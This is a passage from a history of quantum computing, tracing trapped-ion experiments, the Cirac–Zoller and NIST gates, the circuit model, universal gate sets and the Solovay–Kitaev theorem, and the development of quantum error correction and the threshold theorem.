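| Slow the ions, because motion shifts their frequency | Laser cooling (1978), almost to the lowest possible energy by 1989 | Start from a known state |
| Find out which level an ion is in | A laser makes the ion glow in one level and leaves it dark in the other (1986) | Read out a qubit |
| Keep combinations of levels intact | More than ten minutes, in groups of ions (1991) | Store a qubit |

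The group also had a reason to entangle ions. The most promising clocks used only a few ions, so their signals were noisy. In theory, entangling the ions reduces the noise relative to the signal by a factor of the square root of their number, or tenfold for 100 ions. According to NIST (2004), Wineland suggested in 1992 that certain entangled states would make good clocks.

Christopher Monroe, who had joined the group as a postdoctoral researcher that year, was working on this problem when he heard Ekert's talk. According to *Interview of Christopher Monroe* (Zierler, 2021), he had not heard the term "quantum computer" a year earlier, and at first he thought the talk was about simulating quantum physics on an ordinary laptop. He told Harris (2020), in *Quantum computing from the ground up*, that the scheme he and Wineland had for entangling two ions was already a design for a quantum gate,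 "but we didn't know those terms".

### The Cirac–Zoller proposal

Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller, theorists who studied trapped ions, were also listening to Ekert. They knew how to store a qubit in a single ion, set it to a starting value, change it with a laser and read it out. According to Cirac (2024), in *Thirty Years of Ion-Trap Computing Too*, they still lacked a gate between ions, a way to make one ion influence another only when the experimenter wanted it to.

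Their answer was to use the ions' motion. Several ions in a trap line up in a row, held in place by electric fields. They repel one another, so if one of them moves, they all move, and the row can rock back and forth as a whole. This shared motion has energy levels of its own. Cirac and Zoller treated the lowest two as the 0 and 1 of an extra qubit, which any ion in the row could reach. A gate between ion A and ion B then takes four steps:

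1. Lasers cool the shared motion to its lowest level, so that the motion qubit is at 0.
2. A laser pulse on ion A moves its qubit into the motion. If A is at 1, it drops to 0 and the row starts to rock. If A is at 0, nothing happens. If A is in a combination of the two, the motion takes over the same combination.
3. A pulse on ion B takes it to a third energy level and back again. The experimenter chooses a frequency at which B can make the jump only if it is at 1 and can absorb one unit of energy from the motion. The round trip leaves B where it started, but it reverses the sign of the amplitude.
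4. Another pulse on ion A moves its qubit back out of the motion, and the row is at rest again.

The gate's only lasting effect is to flip the sign of the amplitude for both qubits being 1. This does not change the probability of any outcome if the qubits are measured straight away, but it changes which paths cancel later. Together with laser pulses that act on one ion at a time, this gate is enough to build any quantum computation. A and B can be any two ions in the row, even if they are not neighbours.

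The journal received the paper on 30 November 1994, about four months after the Boulder conference, and published it in May 1995. Other physicists had suggested using tiny semiconductor structures, atomic nuclei or single photons between mirrors. Wineland's group thought these would suffer more from decoherence or be hard to extend to many qubits. Researchers at Los Alamos started to build an ion-trap computer of their own. They wrote in *The Los Alamos Trapped Ion Quantum Computer Experiment* that before 1994 the field had lacked both an algorithm for an interesting problem and any realistic hardware.

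### The NIST gate

Wineland remembers reacting to the proposal with "Hey, this is great! We can do this." In December 1994 he offered Monroe a permanent job building the parts of a quantum computer. He told Monroe they could go back to making clocks if the project failed.

Monroe, Meekhof and colleagues (1995), in *Demonstration of a Fundamental Quantum Logic Gate*, carried out the central step of the Cirac–Zoller scheme with a single beryllium ion that supplied both qubits. The control qubit was the two lowest energy levels of the ion's motion in the trap, and the target qubit was a pair of its internal energy levels. The gate was a controlled-NOT, which flips the target only if the control is at 1.

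The gate consisted of three laser pulses and took about 50 microseconds. Suppose the target starts at 0. The first pulse puts it into an equal combination of 0 and 1. The middle pulse is the round trip through a third level, which reverses the sign of the amplitude for 1 only if the control is at 1. The last pulse is the opposite of the first, so it returns the target to 0 if the sign has not changed. If the sign has changed, the amplitudes for 0 cancel and the target ends at 1. The outer two pulses were a technique invented by Norman Ramsey, Wineland's doctoral supervisor, and standard in atomic clocks.

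To test the gate, the group prepared each of the four possible inputs, applied the pulses and measured the result many times. The outputs matched the table for a controlled-NOT "with high probability". The paper charts the measured probabilities but gives no single figure for the gate's accuracy. Cooling had put the ion in its lowest level of motion more than 95% of the time. The group attributed the errors mainly to the remaining motion, imperfect preparation and readout, and decoherence.

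An ordinary switch could have passed this test, because a controlled-NOT on definite 0s and 1s is ordinary logic. The group then tested for interference by varying the frequency of the outer pulses. The probability of finding the target in a given state rose and fell in a regular wave, as in an atomic clock. When they set the control to 1, the wave turned upside down. This is good evidence that the control was acting on the target's amplitudes, but it is not a full check of the gate, because the group did not measure all the signs and other phases that a quantum algorithm depends on.

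A useful computer was a long way off. The decoherence rate was a few thousand per second, so the qubits would have survived perhaps five or ten gates in a row. Factoring a number large enough to matter in cryptography takes roughly a billion steps. The group wrote that a register of two qubits was "not useful for computation", and they had not linked two separate ions. Rainer Blatt's group in Innsbruck first carried out the complete Cirac–Zoller gate in 2003.

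The work went quickly. The journal received the paper in July 1995, less than a year after Ekert's talk, and Monroe recalls having data before the end of 1994. The group moved fast because it had already built the trap and the lasers, and had wanted to entangle ions anyway. It might well have made a similar device for its clocks if Shor had never found his algorithm, though probably without calling it a gate. But Shor's paper gave the group a reason to keep adding qubits, and Monroe told Harris that it "entirely changed our direction of research".

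Where physicists had no such equipment, progress was slower. Monroe told Zierler that when he applied for university posts, departments asked how he could compete with Wineland. After eight years at NIST, he left for the University of Michigan. By his account, no American university then had a group doing these experiments. Wineland later listed more than 30 groups around the world working on quantum information with trapped ions in his Nobel lecture.

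## The circuit model as a division of labour

Monroe and Wineland had worked out how to entangle two ions before they knew that their scheme was a quantum gate. When they published in 1995, they described their laser pulses in terms of the circuit model, in which a quantum computation is a sequence of simple gates on a set of qubits, followed by a measurement. The model let computer scientists design algorithms without knowing what a qubit was made of, and physicists didn't need to know which algorithms would use the gates they built.

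### Qubits, gates and measurement

The state of n qubits is a vector of 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n 0s and 1s. A circuit starts with every qubit at 0, so the amplitude for the string of all 0s is 1 and the others are 0. Each gate acts on one or two qubits and multiplies the vector by a matrix. The matrix must be unitary, which means the squared sizes of the amplitudes still add up to 1 afterwards and another gate can undo the change. Measuring the qubits at the end gives a string of 0s and 1s.

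The number of gates measures how much work a computation takes. Preskill explains the other rules as precautions against hiding work that this count would miss. A gate on all n qubits could do the whole computation in one step, so each gate must act on only a few qubits. An ordinary computer must be able to write out the circuit for any input length in polynomial time, because otherwise the designer could build the answers into the circuit. Measurement is random, so by convention the circuit needs to give the right answer only two thirds of the time. Running it repeatedly and taking a majority vote makes an error as unlikely as needed.

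The simplest interesting circuit applies two gates to two qubits. A Hadamard gate acts on the first qubit, and then a controlled-NOT (CNOT) flips the second qubit if the first is 1. If a qubit has amplitudes a for 0 and b for 1, the Hadamard gate changes them to (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. In a larger register, it does this to the amplitudes of every pair of strings that differ only in the qubit it acts on, which here means 00 with 10 and 01 with 11. The CNOT swaps the amplitudes for 10 and 11.

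| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the Hadamard gate | 1/√2 | 0 | 1/√2 | 0 |
| After the CNOT | 1/√2 | 0 | 0 | 1/√2 |

These are the amplitudes of an entangled pair, which the circuit has produced at a cost of two gates.

Adding a third gate shows how entanglement can prevent paths from cancelling. A qubit that starts as 0 returns to 0 after two Hadamard gates in a row, because the two paths to 1 cancel. If the CNOT comes between them, the second Hadamard gate on the first qubit gives amplitudes of 1/2 for 00, 01 and 10, and −1/2 for 11. The two paths that take the first qubit to 1 still have opposite signs, but one ends at 10 and the other at 11. Paths cancel only if they end in the same state of the whole register, so the first qubit is now measured as 1 half the time. Decoherence prevents cancellation in the same way, with a stray photon or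 atom in place of the second qubit.

### From Turing machines to circuits

Deutsch introduced a version of this model in 1989. He described networks of quantum gates joined by wires, and showed that copies of a single three-qubit gate were enough to build any of them. But he was mainly interested in what the networks could compute, and gave little attention to the resources they would need.

Yao, a computer scientist at Princeton, supplied the missing theory in *Quantum Circuit Complexity* (1993). He excluded feedback loops, defined a circuit's size as its number of gates, and proved that a circuit of polynomial size can do anything a quantum Turing machine can do in polynomial time.

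The proof represents the Turing machine's tape with wires. In t steps, the machine's head can't move more than t squares from its start, so the circuit needs wires for only 2t + 1 squares. To imitate one step, a row of identical small blocks acts along the tape, each on three neighbouring squares. If the head is at the middle square, the block makes the machine's next move. Otherwise the block should do nothing, but this rule can send two different situations to the same result, which no unitary gate can do. Yao noticed that some states of the wires never occur in a real run, so a block can treat those in any way. He proved that this freedom always makes a unitary block possible. Each step takes about 2t blocks, so the circuit's size grows as the square of t.

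The reverse simulation, of a circuit by a quantum Turing machine, is much easier. Molina and Watrous (2018), in *Revisiting the simulation of quantum Turing machines by quantum circuits*, credit Yao's proof with allowing researchers to switch to circuits, which most had done by the mid to late 1990s. One reason to switch was that even loops and branches are not straightforward on a quantum Turing machine, as Bernstein and Vazirani warned in *Quantum Complexity Theory*, the full version of their 1993 paper. A circuit is also closer to a laboratory procedure, since an experimenter can read it from left to right as a list of operations on particular qubits.

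### Universal gate sets

Deutsch's three-qubit gate looked hard to build. David DiVincenzo, a physicist at IBM, wrote in *Two-bit gates are universal for quantum computation* that it was extremely difficult to imagine a device in which three spins interact at once. Spins interacting two at a time were easier to imagine, and he proved that two-qubit gates can be combined to perform any quantum computation. Deutsch, Barenco and Ekert (1995) then showed in *Universality in Quantum Computation* that almost any gate on two or more qubits is universal in this sense.

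Barenco and eight co-authors gave the most useful version in *Elementary gates for quantum computation* (1995). They proved that the CNOT and all single-qubit gates can together build every unitary operation on any number of qubits, and they counted how many of these gates various larger operations need. The group included computer scientists and mathematicians such as Richard Cleve and Shor, and physicists such as DiVincenzo and Harald Weinfurter. They did much of the work at the Turin workshop in October 1994, and did not address how to build the gates.

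An experimenter who could already control single qubits now needed only one more gate, and it didn't have to be the CNOT. The Cirac–Zoller gate flips the sign of the amplitude for 11, and applying a Hadamard gate to the second qubit before and after it produces a CNOT. *Mathematical Models of Contemporary Elementary Quantum Computing Devices* gives a more general result for atomic and optical devices: a gate that rotates the amplitude for 11 by any fixed angle other than a whole number of turns is universal when combined with single-qubit rotations.

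Even with a universal gate set, some operations take impractically many gates. The number of circuits with T gates grows roughly exponentially with T, but the number of clearly different states of n qubits grows doubly exponentially with n, so circuits of reasonable size can't produce most states. The theorems guarantee only that a computation feasible with one universal gate set stays feasible with another, and even this needs one more result.

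### The Solovay–Kitaev theorem

Barenco and colleagues allowed infinitely many single-qubit gates, because a gate can rotate an amplitude by any angle. But a machine that corrects its errors can usually perform only a short list of gates reliably. A common list is the Hadamard gate, the CNOT and the T gate, which rotates the amplitude for 1 by an eighth of a turn. Shor's algorithm needs much finer rotations, so the machine must approximate them with sequences of gates from the list.

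These sequences could have been impractically long. In *The Solovay-Kitaev algorithm*, Dawson and Nielsen (2005) consider what happens if the length grows in proportion to the accuracy. Errors add up, so each gate in a circuit of m gates must be about m times as accurate as the final result. The total number of gates then grows as m², which could cancel the whole advantage of some quantum algorithms.

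The Solovay–Kitaev theorem, named after Alexei Kitaev and the mathematician Robert Solovay, rules this out. If a finite set of gates can approximate every operation and includes each gate's inverse, it can approximate any operation to within an error of ε using a sequence of gates whose length grows only as a fixed power of log(1/ε). In Dawson and Nielsen's version, the power is about 3.97. Going from 10 to 20 digits of accuracy then makes the sequence about 16 times as long, whereas the proportional rule would make it ten billion times as long.

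Their method runs on an ordinary computer, which starts with the closest match to the desired gate in a table of short sequences. The remaining error is itself a gate that does almost nothing. The computer finds two other gates, V and W, such that performing V, performing W, undoing V and then undoing W has exactly the effect of this small gate. If order made no difference, the four steps would cancel completely, so their combined effect is much smaller than that of V or W alone. The computer approximates V and W in the same way as the original gate, and most of the new errors cancel too. An error of one in 10,000 falls to about six in a million, and the sequence becomes five times as long.

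Mathematicians are still improving the theorem. *Breaking the cubic barrier in the Solovay-Kitaev algorithm* (Kuperberg, 2023) reduced the power from just above 3, the best earlier result for general gate sets, to about 1.44. According to *Quantum Compiling* (2021), no method can get below 1. For a single qubit, *Breaking the cubic barrier for the inverse-free Solovay-Kitaev algorithm* (2026) gives a power of about 2.988 even if the gate set lacks inverses. Dawson and Nielsen had not known whether any such result was possible.

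If one laboratory can run an algorithm with a polynomial number of its gates, another laboratory with different gates can translate the circuit and still need only a polynomial number. The same problems are therefore easy for both laboratories, even if they find different gates easy to implement.

### What each side could leave out

Theorists could now prove that quantum computers solve a problem efficiently without specifying the hardware. By 2000 they knew that quantum computers gave no speed-up for applying a function to its own output repeatedly, a moderate one for searching a list, and apparently an exponential one for factoring. None of these results depended on the properties of ions or photons.

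Experimenters could work without most of the complexity theory. *The Physical Implementation of Quantum Computation* (DiVincenzo, 2000) summarised the algorithms in about a page before turning to how to build the machine. It set out five requirements, now known as the DiVincenzo criteria, that DiVincenzo and his colleagues had been discussing for several years.

| Criterion | In the circuit model | In the laboratory |
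|---|---|---|
| A scalable system of well-characterised qubits | n qubits, for any n | Know each qubit's energy levels and interactions, and keep it out of unwanted levels |
| A way to set the qubits to a simple starting state | Every qubit starts at 0 | Cool or measure the qubits, and keep supplying fresh 0s for error correction |
| Decoherence times much longer than a gate | No counterpart | 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as one gate, by the estimates of 2000 |
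| A universal set of gates | A short list of gates | Switch interactions on and off accurately, and show how they make a CNOT |
| Measurement of individual qubits | Read out the answer | Read one qubit without disturbing the others |

He added two requirements for machines that communicate. These machines must convert stationary qubits into "flying" ones, usually photons, and send these reliably from place to place.

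Most of the list is obvious to a computer scientist. *Quantum Computation and Spin Electronics*, an earlier paper on the criteria, calls them "extremely trivial" as requirements for a computer, then translates them into the language of physics, where they are hard to meet. The NIST qubits of 1995 would have lasted for perhaps five or ten gates, about a thousandth of the third criterion's minimum.

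Physicists could get even the first criterion wrong. Two quantum dots, tiny traps for electrons, can share one electron, which may be in the left dot, the right dot or a combination of both. Together the dots make only one qubit, although they look like two entangled qubits, each recording whether its dot is occupied. Two qubits could be in a combination of both empty and both full, but the dots can't, because the number of electrons would have to differ. DiVincenzo wrote that reasoning of this kind had ended various proposals before they were properly under way.

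Other requirements left more room for compromise. If a measurement is right 90% of the time, running the computation three times and taking a majority vote raises this to 97%. The shared motion of trapped ions provides the interaction that their internal states lack, but it also adds another route for decoherence. Using it for one gate at a time makes it harder to run gates in parallel, which error correction requires.

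The criteria let researchers with very different equipment compare their progress. *Experimental Quantum Computation with Nuclear Spins in Liquid Solution* goes through them one by one for molecules in a magnetic field, and *Quantum Dots* does the same for electrons in semiconductors. The criteria could also expose a weakness that early demonstrations hid. The early experiments with molecules in liquids ran small algorithms, but they never cooled their qubits to a definite starting state, and DiVincenzo reported that the method could not scale up unless researchers found a way to do so.

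### Computers that do not look like circuits

Physicists soon proposed several quantum computers that looked nothing like circuits. The circuit model would have been a poor basis for a shared field if it failed to describe machines that physicists could build.

In 2000 Edward Farhi, a physicist at MIT, and three colleagues proposed adiabatic quantum computing, which doesn't use separate gates. The qubits start in the lowest-energy state of a simple system. The experimenter slowly changes the forces on them until the lowest-energy state encodes the answer to a problem. If the change is slow enough, the qubits stay in the lowest-energy state.

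A circuit can imitate this process by dividing the time into short steps and, within each step, applying the forces one after another instead of all at once. The order matters only slightly if the steps are short. Preskill shows that when each force acts only among a few neighbouring qubits, the number of gates grows roughly as the square of the system's size multiplied by the running time. This method provides the detailed algorithm that Feynman's 1982 proposal to simulate physics lacked.

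It was harder to prove the converse, that an adiabatic machine can simulate any circuit with polynomial overhead. The computer scientist Dorit Aharonov and five colleagues did so in 2004. They designed a system whose lowest-energy state combines every stage of the circuit's computation, with extra qubits as a clock to label each stage. Measuring the clock sometimes gives the final stage, and the other qubits then hold the circuit's output.

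Kitaev's topological model, from 1997, relies on anyons, particle-like disturbances that can exist in some two-dimensional materials. Moving certain anyons around one another changes their joint quantum state in a way that depends only on how their paths wind together, so small wobbles in the paths have no effect. Kitaev, the mathematician Michael Freedman and their colleagues showed that circuits can simulate such a machine efficiently, and that suitable anyons can carry out any circuit. DiVincenzo found the idea very elegant but could not see how to turn it into an experiment, because physicists had not agreed on any material that had the right anyons.

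In measurement-based computing, which Robert Raussendorf and Hans Briegel proposed in 2001, the machine entangles all its qubits at the start and then only measures them one at a time. These measurements can replace gates. For example, suppose one qubit holds some unknown state and a second is in an equal combination of 0 and 1. A sign-flip gate entangles them, and the experimenter applies a Hadamard gate to the first and measures it. If the result is 0, the second qubit holds the original state with a Hadamard gate applied to it. If the result is 1, it holds that state with 0 and 1 exchanged, and later steps can allow for this. Each gate in a circuit takes only a few such measurements, and a circuit can easily carry out the whole procedure, so the two models are equivalent up to polynomial overhead.

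These results meant that theorems about which problems quantum computers can solve efficiently applied to all of these machines. The results don't prove that circuits capture every computation that physics allows. Preskill thinks there is a persuasive case that circuits can efficiently simulate the known forces between particles, apart from gravity, but nobody yet knows whether they can do the same for black holes.

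### What a gate count hides

Someone building the machine needs more than equivalence up to a polynomial slowdown. Multiplying the running time by n² is a polynomial change, but for a thousand qubits it turns an hour into more than a century.

Even for a single circuit, the number of gates is a poor guide to how a real machine will perform, because a circuit diagram doesn't show how long the machine's gates take, whether they can run in parallel, which qubits they can link or how often they fail. In 2021 Preskill compared the two leading kinds of hardware. Gates in an ion trap could link any two ions, but usually took at least tens of microseconds and ran one at a time. Gates on superconducting chips took tens of nanoseconds and could run in parallel, but the good ones linked only neighbouring qubits. To link two distant qubits, a chip has to move their states together by a series of swaps,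 and each swap normally takes three CNOTs. On both kinds of machine, about one two-qubit gate in a hundred went wrong.

*Heterogeneous architectures enable a 138x reduction in physical qubit requirements* (Mundada, Khindanov and colleagues, 2026) takes such details into account. The team, at the quantum control company Q-CTRL, started from an existing version of Shor's algorithm that factors 2,048-bit numbers using 1,399 logical qubits, each encoded in many noisy physical ones. In efficient versions of the algorithm, the average qubit is idle about 96 to 97% of the time. Idle qubits add nothing to the gate count, but they still decohere and need protection, so the team moved them into separate memory units and kept the processors small.

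They estimate that this machine would need 381,000 physical qubits and 9.2 days if each qubit could interact only with its neighbours on a grid. A special unit for addition would cut the time to 4.9 days but raise the number of qubits to 439,000. If qubits in the memory could also interact over long distances, 190,000 would be enough. The team notes that other recent estimates are about 100,000 qubits if any qubit can interact with any other, or about 10,000 if the computation can run for around 120 years.

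All of these figures are calculations for machines that don't exist, and the team extrapolated from devices with 100 to 200 qubits. Still, the estimates for the same problem differ by a factor of more than 40 in qubits and several thousand in time, which shows how much the physical assumptions matter. Even this team kept to the old division of labour in one respect. It noted that running parts of the algorithm's main loop in parallel might give a better result, but left that to algorithm designers.

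## Error correction and the threshold theorem

Every recent estimate of the quantum computer needed to factor a 2,048-bit number assumes that the computer corrects its own errors as it runs. In 1994 nobody knew how to do that with qubits, and the physicists who knew most about decoherence had good reasons to think it impossible. Researchers took about two and a half years to work out how, drawing on coding theory, complexity theory and a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann.

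### The case against quantum computers

Landauer raised the objection at Santa Fe in May 1994. If a machine can't correct errors, a computation of N steps comes out right only if each step is accurate to about one part in N. A useful factoring run would have needed an accuracy of about one part in a billion, and Shor recalls that experimental physicists thought this was "absolutely impossible".

Landauer also thought that small errors were more dangerous in a quantum computer than in an ordinary one. An ordinary chip constantly restores slightly degraded bits to 0 or 1. A quantum computer's amplitudes vary continuously, like the voltages in an analogue computer. If a laser pulse lasts slightly too long, it leaves an amplitude slightly wrong, and there is no fixed value to restore it to. Physics Today reported in March 1996 that he expected such errors to build up and quickly ruin a long calculation.

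The Santa Fe workshop also interested William Unruh, a physicist at the University of British Columbia. In *Maintaining coherence in Quantum Computers*, Unruh (1995) worked out what happens to a memory of L qubits when each interacts weakly with warm surroundings. The chance that the whole superposition survives falls exponentially with L and, in a long computation, with the running time as well. Unruh showed that repeating Shor's algorithm until a run survived, and checking each proposed factor by division, would take a number of runs that grows exponentially with the length of the number being factored. This would cancel the algorithm's advantage. *Quantum Computers and Dissipation* also found an exponential decline, whether the surroundings act on each qubit separately or on many at once.

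The most quoted attack came in August 1996 from Haroche and Raimond, two Paris physicists who did experiments with single atoms and photons. In *Quantum Computing*, they compared how long a qubit lasts with how long a gate takes, and argued that the ratio, R, must be at least the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates. Factoring even a four-bit number would take about 20 qubits and 20,000 gates, so R would have to be 400,000. For a 400-bit number, it would have to be about 4 × 10¹¹. They put the gate time of the NIST ion trap at a tenth of a millisecond, so a qubit would have to last about a year to factor the 400-bit number.

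Faster gates would not have solved the problem. The NIST laser acted on the ion through a short-lived energy level that the ion was not supposed to occupy. Raising the laser power speeds up the gate, but it also makes the ion more likely to jump to that level and emit a photon, which ruins the computation. Haroche and Raimond calculated that R could not go much above three million for gates of this type. Without error correction, an optical quantum computer could therefore factor at most a four-bit number.

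### Why the classical remedies seemed useless

Engineers had long known how to get reliable results from unreliable parts. A program can save its state periodically and go back to the last good copy after a failure. Von Neumann had shown that a computer with faulty components can calculate reliably if it keeps many copies of every bit, compares them continually and repairs the ones that disagree.

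Quantum mechanics seemed to forbid error correction. Checking for errors requires measurement, which destroys the combination of states that the algorithm needs. Saving a backup requires copying the state, and by the no-cloning theorem no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The theorem also rules out using four good copies to repair a bad one, because that amounts to making a fifth copy.

A CNOT gate whose target starts at 0 copies a 0 or a 1, giving 00 or 11, but it doesn't copy a superposition. If a qubit has amplitudes a for 0 and b for 1, the gate produces an entangled pair with amplitudes a for 00 and b for 11, not two separate qubits that each have amplitudes a and b. Shor realised that error correction could use this kind of entanglement instead of true copies.

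### Measuring the error without measuring the data

The simplest classical code repeats each bit three times and takes a majority vote. The quantum version uses two CNOT gates to encode one qubit in three, with amplitude a for 000 and b for 111. To find a flipped qubit, the machine compares the qubits in pairs, without measuring any of them individually.

| Flipped qubit | State | Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 |
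|---|---|---|---|
| None | a for 000, b for 111 | same | same |
| 1 | a for 100, b for 011 | different | same |
| 2 | a for 010, b for 101 | different | different |
| 3 | a for 001, b for 110 | same | different |

For each comparison, the machine takes a spare qubit set to 0, applies a CNOT from each qubit in the pair to the spare, and measures the spare. The result is 1 if the qubits in the pair differ. In every row, both parts of the state give the same results, so the measurements reveal which qubit flipped but nothing about a or b. They therefore leave the combination intact, and the machine flips the faulty qubit back.

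This also answers much of Landauer's worry about small errors. Suppose a badly timed pulse rotates qubit 1 a little, so that the state is mostly correct but includes the flipped version with an amplitude of 0.1. The comparison then gives "same" 99% of the time, and the measurement leaves the three qubits in the correct state. The other 1% of the time it gives "different", and qubit 1 has flipped completely, an error the machine can repair. The amplitudes are continuous, but the measurement turns a small error into either no error or a full one. A table in slides by Bennett lists good error correction as possible for digital and quantum information but not for analogue information.

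Shor later discovered that the Israeli physicist Asher Peres had described the three-qubit code in 1985. Peres wanted to do ordinary computing with quantum parts, so he could ignore the other kind of error, a phase flip, which reverses the sign of the amplitude for 1. Decoherence produces this kind of error, because a stray photon that records whether a qubit is 0 or 1 has the same effect as a phase flip that happens with probability 1/2. The three-qubit code makes phase flips more likely to corrupt the encoded state, since a flip on any of the three qubits changes b to −b and the comparisons don't detect it.

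Shor's way round this was to use the Hadamard transformation, which turns phase flips into bit flips and bit flips into phase flips. If the machine applies it to all three qubits of the code, the result protects against phase flips and is three times as vulnerable to bit flips. Shor then used both codes, one inside the other, a standard technique in coding theory called concatenation. The first code spreads a qubit over three, and the second spreads each of those over three more. Leaving out a common factor of 1/√8, the encoded values are:

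- 0 becomes (000 + 111)(000 + 111)(000 + 111)
- 1 becomes (000 − 111)(000 − 111)(000 − 111)

Two comparisons inside each block of three qubits detect a bit flip. Two further checks compare the signs of neighbouring blocks to detect a phase flip. Anything that can happen to a single qubit is a combination of no error, a bit flip, a phase flip and both flips together, so these eight checks are enough to repair any error on any one of the nine qubits.

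### From Hamming's code to stabilizer codes

Shor had never studied error-correcting codes formally, but he had picked up some of the theory while working in the mathematics centre at Bell Labs. Classical coding theorists, beginning with Richard Hamming, had moved beyond repetition codes less than fifty years earlier, and Shor looked for quantum codes by following the same progression.

Hamming's seven-bit code uses three checks, each of which tests whether four of the bits contain an even number of 1s. In the version Shor gives, the first check covers bits 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second covers bits 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the third covers bits 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each single-bit flip produces a different pattern of passed and failed checks. If bit 5 flips, for example, the first check passes and the other two fail.

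Certain combinations of Hamming's codewords remain combinations of his codewords when a Hadamard gate acts on every qubit. The same three checks can therefore detect bit flips and, after a round of Hadamard gates, phase flips. The resulting code uses seven qubits instead of nine to protect one. Andrew Steane, a physicist at Oxford, independently found the same code at about the same time.

Shor showed the code to Robert Calderbank, a coding theorist, and they worked out a general recipe, which Steane also found, for building quantum codes from classical ones. It uses the checks of one classical code to catch bit flips and those of another to catch phase flips. Each bit-flip check must share an even number of qubits with each phase-flip check, because otherwise measuring one would disturb the other. These are now called CSS codes, after Calderbank, Shor and Steane. The recipe let coding theorists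 apply decades of work on classical codes to quantum ones.

Groups at Los Alamos and IBM then searched by computer, and each found a code with only five qubits. The two codes looked different but turned out to be equivalent, and nobody understood their structure. Shor asked the mathematician Neil Sloane how to compute a code's symmetries, and Sloane sent him a sample program from his own research on another problem. The symmetry group Shor computed had 5,160,960 elements and was the same group as the one in Sloane's research.

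That coincidence led to the theory of stabilizer codes, which Daniel Gottesman developed at the same time. The theory defines a code by its checks instead of by the amplitudes of its states. Each check is a combination of bit flips and phase flips that leaves every encoded state unchanged. Eight checks define the nine-qubit code, whereas writing out a single nine-qubit state takes 512 amplitudes.

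The codes were also useful in cryptography. In the late 1980s, Shor had given up on proving BB84 secure. In 2000, he and Preskill found a simple proof based on CSS codes, after he noticed that a much more complicated earlier proof by Dominic Mayers used them implicitly.

### Computing with faulty gates

Haroche and Raimond knew about error-correcting codes but still objected that coherence would be lost whenever an error went undetected, and that every imperfect operation in the repair would add more errors. They called the large-scale quantum machine "the computer scientist's dream" and "the experimenter's nightmare". A useful scheme had to remove errors faster than its own gates introduced them.

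The machine also had to compute without decoding its qubits, since a decoded qubit has no protection. But gates spread errors. If the control of a CNOT has flipped, the target comes out wrong too. When both qubits belong to the same block, one error becomes two, which is more than the seven-qubit code can repair. Shor avoided this by building a CNOT between two encoded qubits out of seven ordinary CNOTs, each from one qubit in the control block to the matching qubit in the target block. A single fault then damages at most one qubit in each block.

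This works for a family called the Clifford gates, which includes the Hadamard gate and the CNOT. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum computer needs at least one gate from outside the family. Shor chose the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. In his method, the machine first prepares three spare encoded qubits in an equal combination of 000, 100, 010 and 111, where the last value is 1 only when the other two are. It then uses up this state, with Clifford gates and measurements, to perform a Toffoli gate on the data. Current designs still rely on states of this kind, now called magic states, and preparing them takes up much of the machine.

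With an error rate of ε per gate, Shor's scheme could run for about exp(c/ε^(1/4)) gates, where c is a constant. Without error correction, going from a million gates to a trillion would require gates a million times as accurate. With Shor's scheme, they would need to be only 16 times as accurate. Longer computations still needed better hardware, however, and Shor wanted to prove that once gates were accurate enough, computations could be made longer without improving them further.

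### The threshold theorem

Two groups removed the limit by concatenating Shor's construction with itself many times. One was Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or, computer scientists in Jerusalem, whose paper appeared at STOC in 1997. The other was the mathematician Emanuel Knill and the physicists Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek, at Los Alamos. Kitaev achieved the same goal with the topological codes behind his anyon computer. Preskill notes that by the end of 1996, theorists understood in principle how to scale up a quantum computer.

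The threshold theorem states that if the error rate per gate is below a fixed constant, computations of any length can be made reliable at modest extra cost. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that each gate fails with probability p, and that the code can repair one error per block. An encoded gate fails only if at least two of its parts fail, which has a probability of about Cp², where C is the number of pairs that can do harm. This is smaller than p if p is below 1/C, and 1/C is the threshold, p_th. If the machine then treats the encoded qubits as raw material and encodes them again, the new error rate is C times the square of the last one. After k levels it is

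p_k = p_th (p/p_th)^(2^k).

The figures in the table are for a threshold of 1%, gates that fail one time in a thousand, and a code that encodes each qubit in seven at every level.

| Levels of encoding, k | Qubits in the block, 7ᵏ | Error rate, p_k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 7 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 49 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 343 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 | 2,401 | 10⁻¹⁸ |

A computation of a billion encoded gates would fail about one time in ten with three levels of encoding, and about one time in a billion with four. The number of levels grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the computation's length, so the overhead grows slowly. Above the threshold, the same formula shows that encoding increases the error rate. If gates failed 2% of the time, one level of encoding would raise the error rate to 4%, and two levels to 16%.

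The example makes the seven-qubit code look better than it is. It leaves out the spare qubits used for checking, and its 1% threshold is too optimistic because the code has far more than a hundred harmful pairs. In 1996 Shor estimated that R would have to reach somewhere between 10⁴ and 10⁸. Monroe and Wineland reported this estimate in a reply to Haroche and Raimond, printed that November in Physics Today's *Future of Quantum Computing Proves to Be Debatable*. Their own gate had an R of about ten, but they pointed out that they had built it with the least effort that would show the effect, and they called the obstacles "technical, not fundamental".

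Haroche and Raimond disagreed with those words. They thought that, under known physics, decoherence would defeat any large machine, and that error-correcting codes would make experiments that were already very hard unmanageable. They expected the dispute to be settled eventually, perhaps in a decade. It was still open in 2012, when Haroche and David Wineland shared the Nobel Prize in Physics.

Even so, the theorem changed the accuracy experimenters had to aim for. In 1994 the required accuracy rose with the length of the computation, and was hopelessly high for any useful task. After 1996 it was a fixed number, and once a laboratory had passed it, longer computations would need more qubits but not better ones. DiVincenzo's requirement that a qubit should stay coherent for 10,000 to 100,000 gate operations came from estimates of this threshold. Shor credits the theorem with an "outburst of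 research" into how to build quantum computers.

### What the theorem assumes about noise

The proof assumes a mathematical model of noise that real devices may not fit. According to Preskill, the main condition is that errors are "not too common or too strongly correlated". If two faults in the same block are independent, their joint probability is p². If a single event can cause both, the joint probability may be closer to p, and encoding does not help. The theorem also assumes that the error rate per gate stays the same as the machine grows, that gates can run in parallel, and that fresh qubits are available for the checks.

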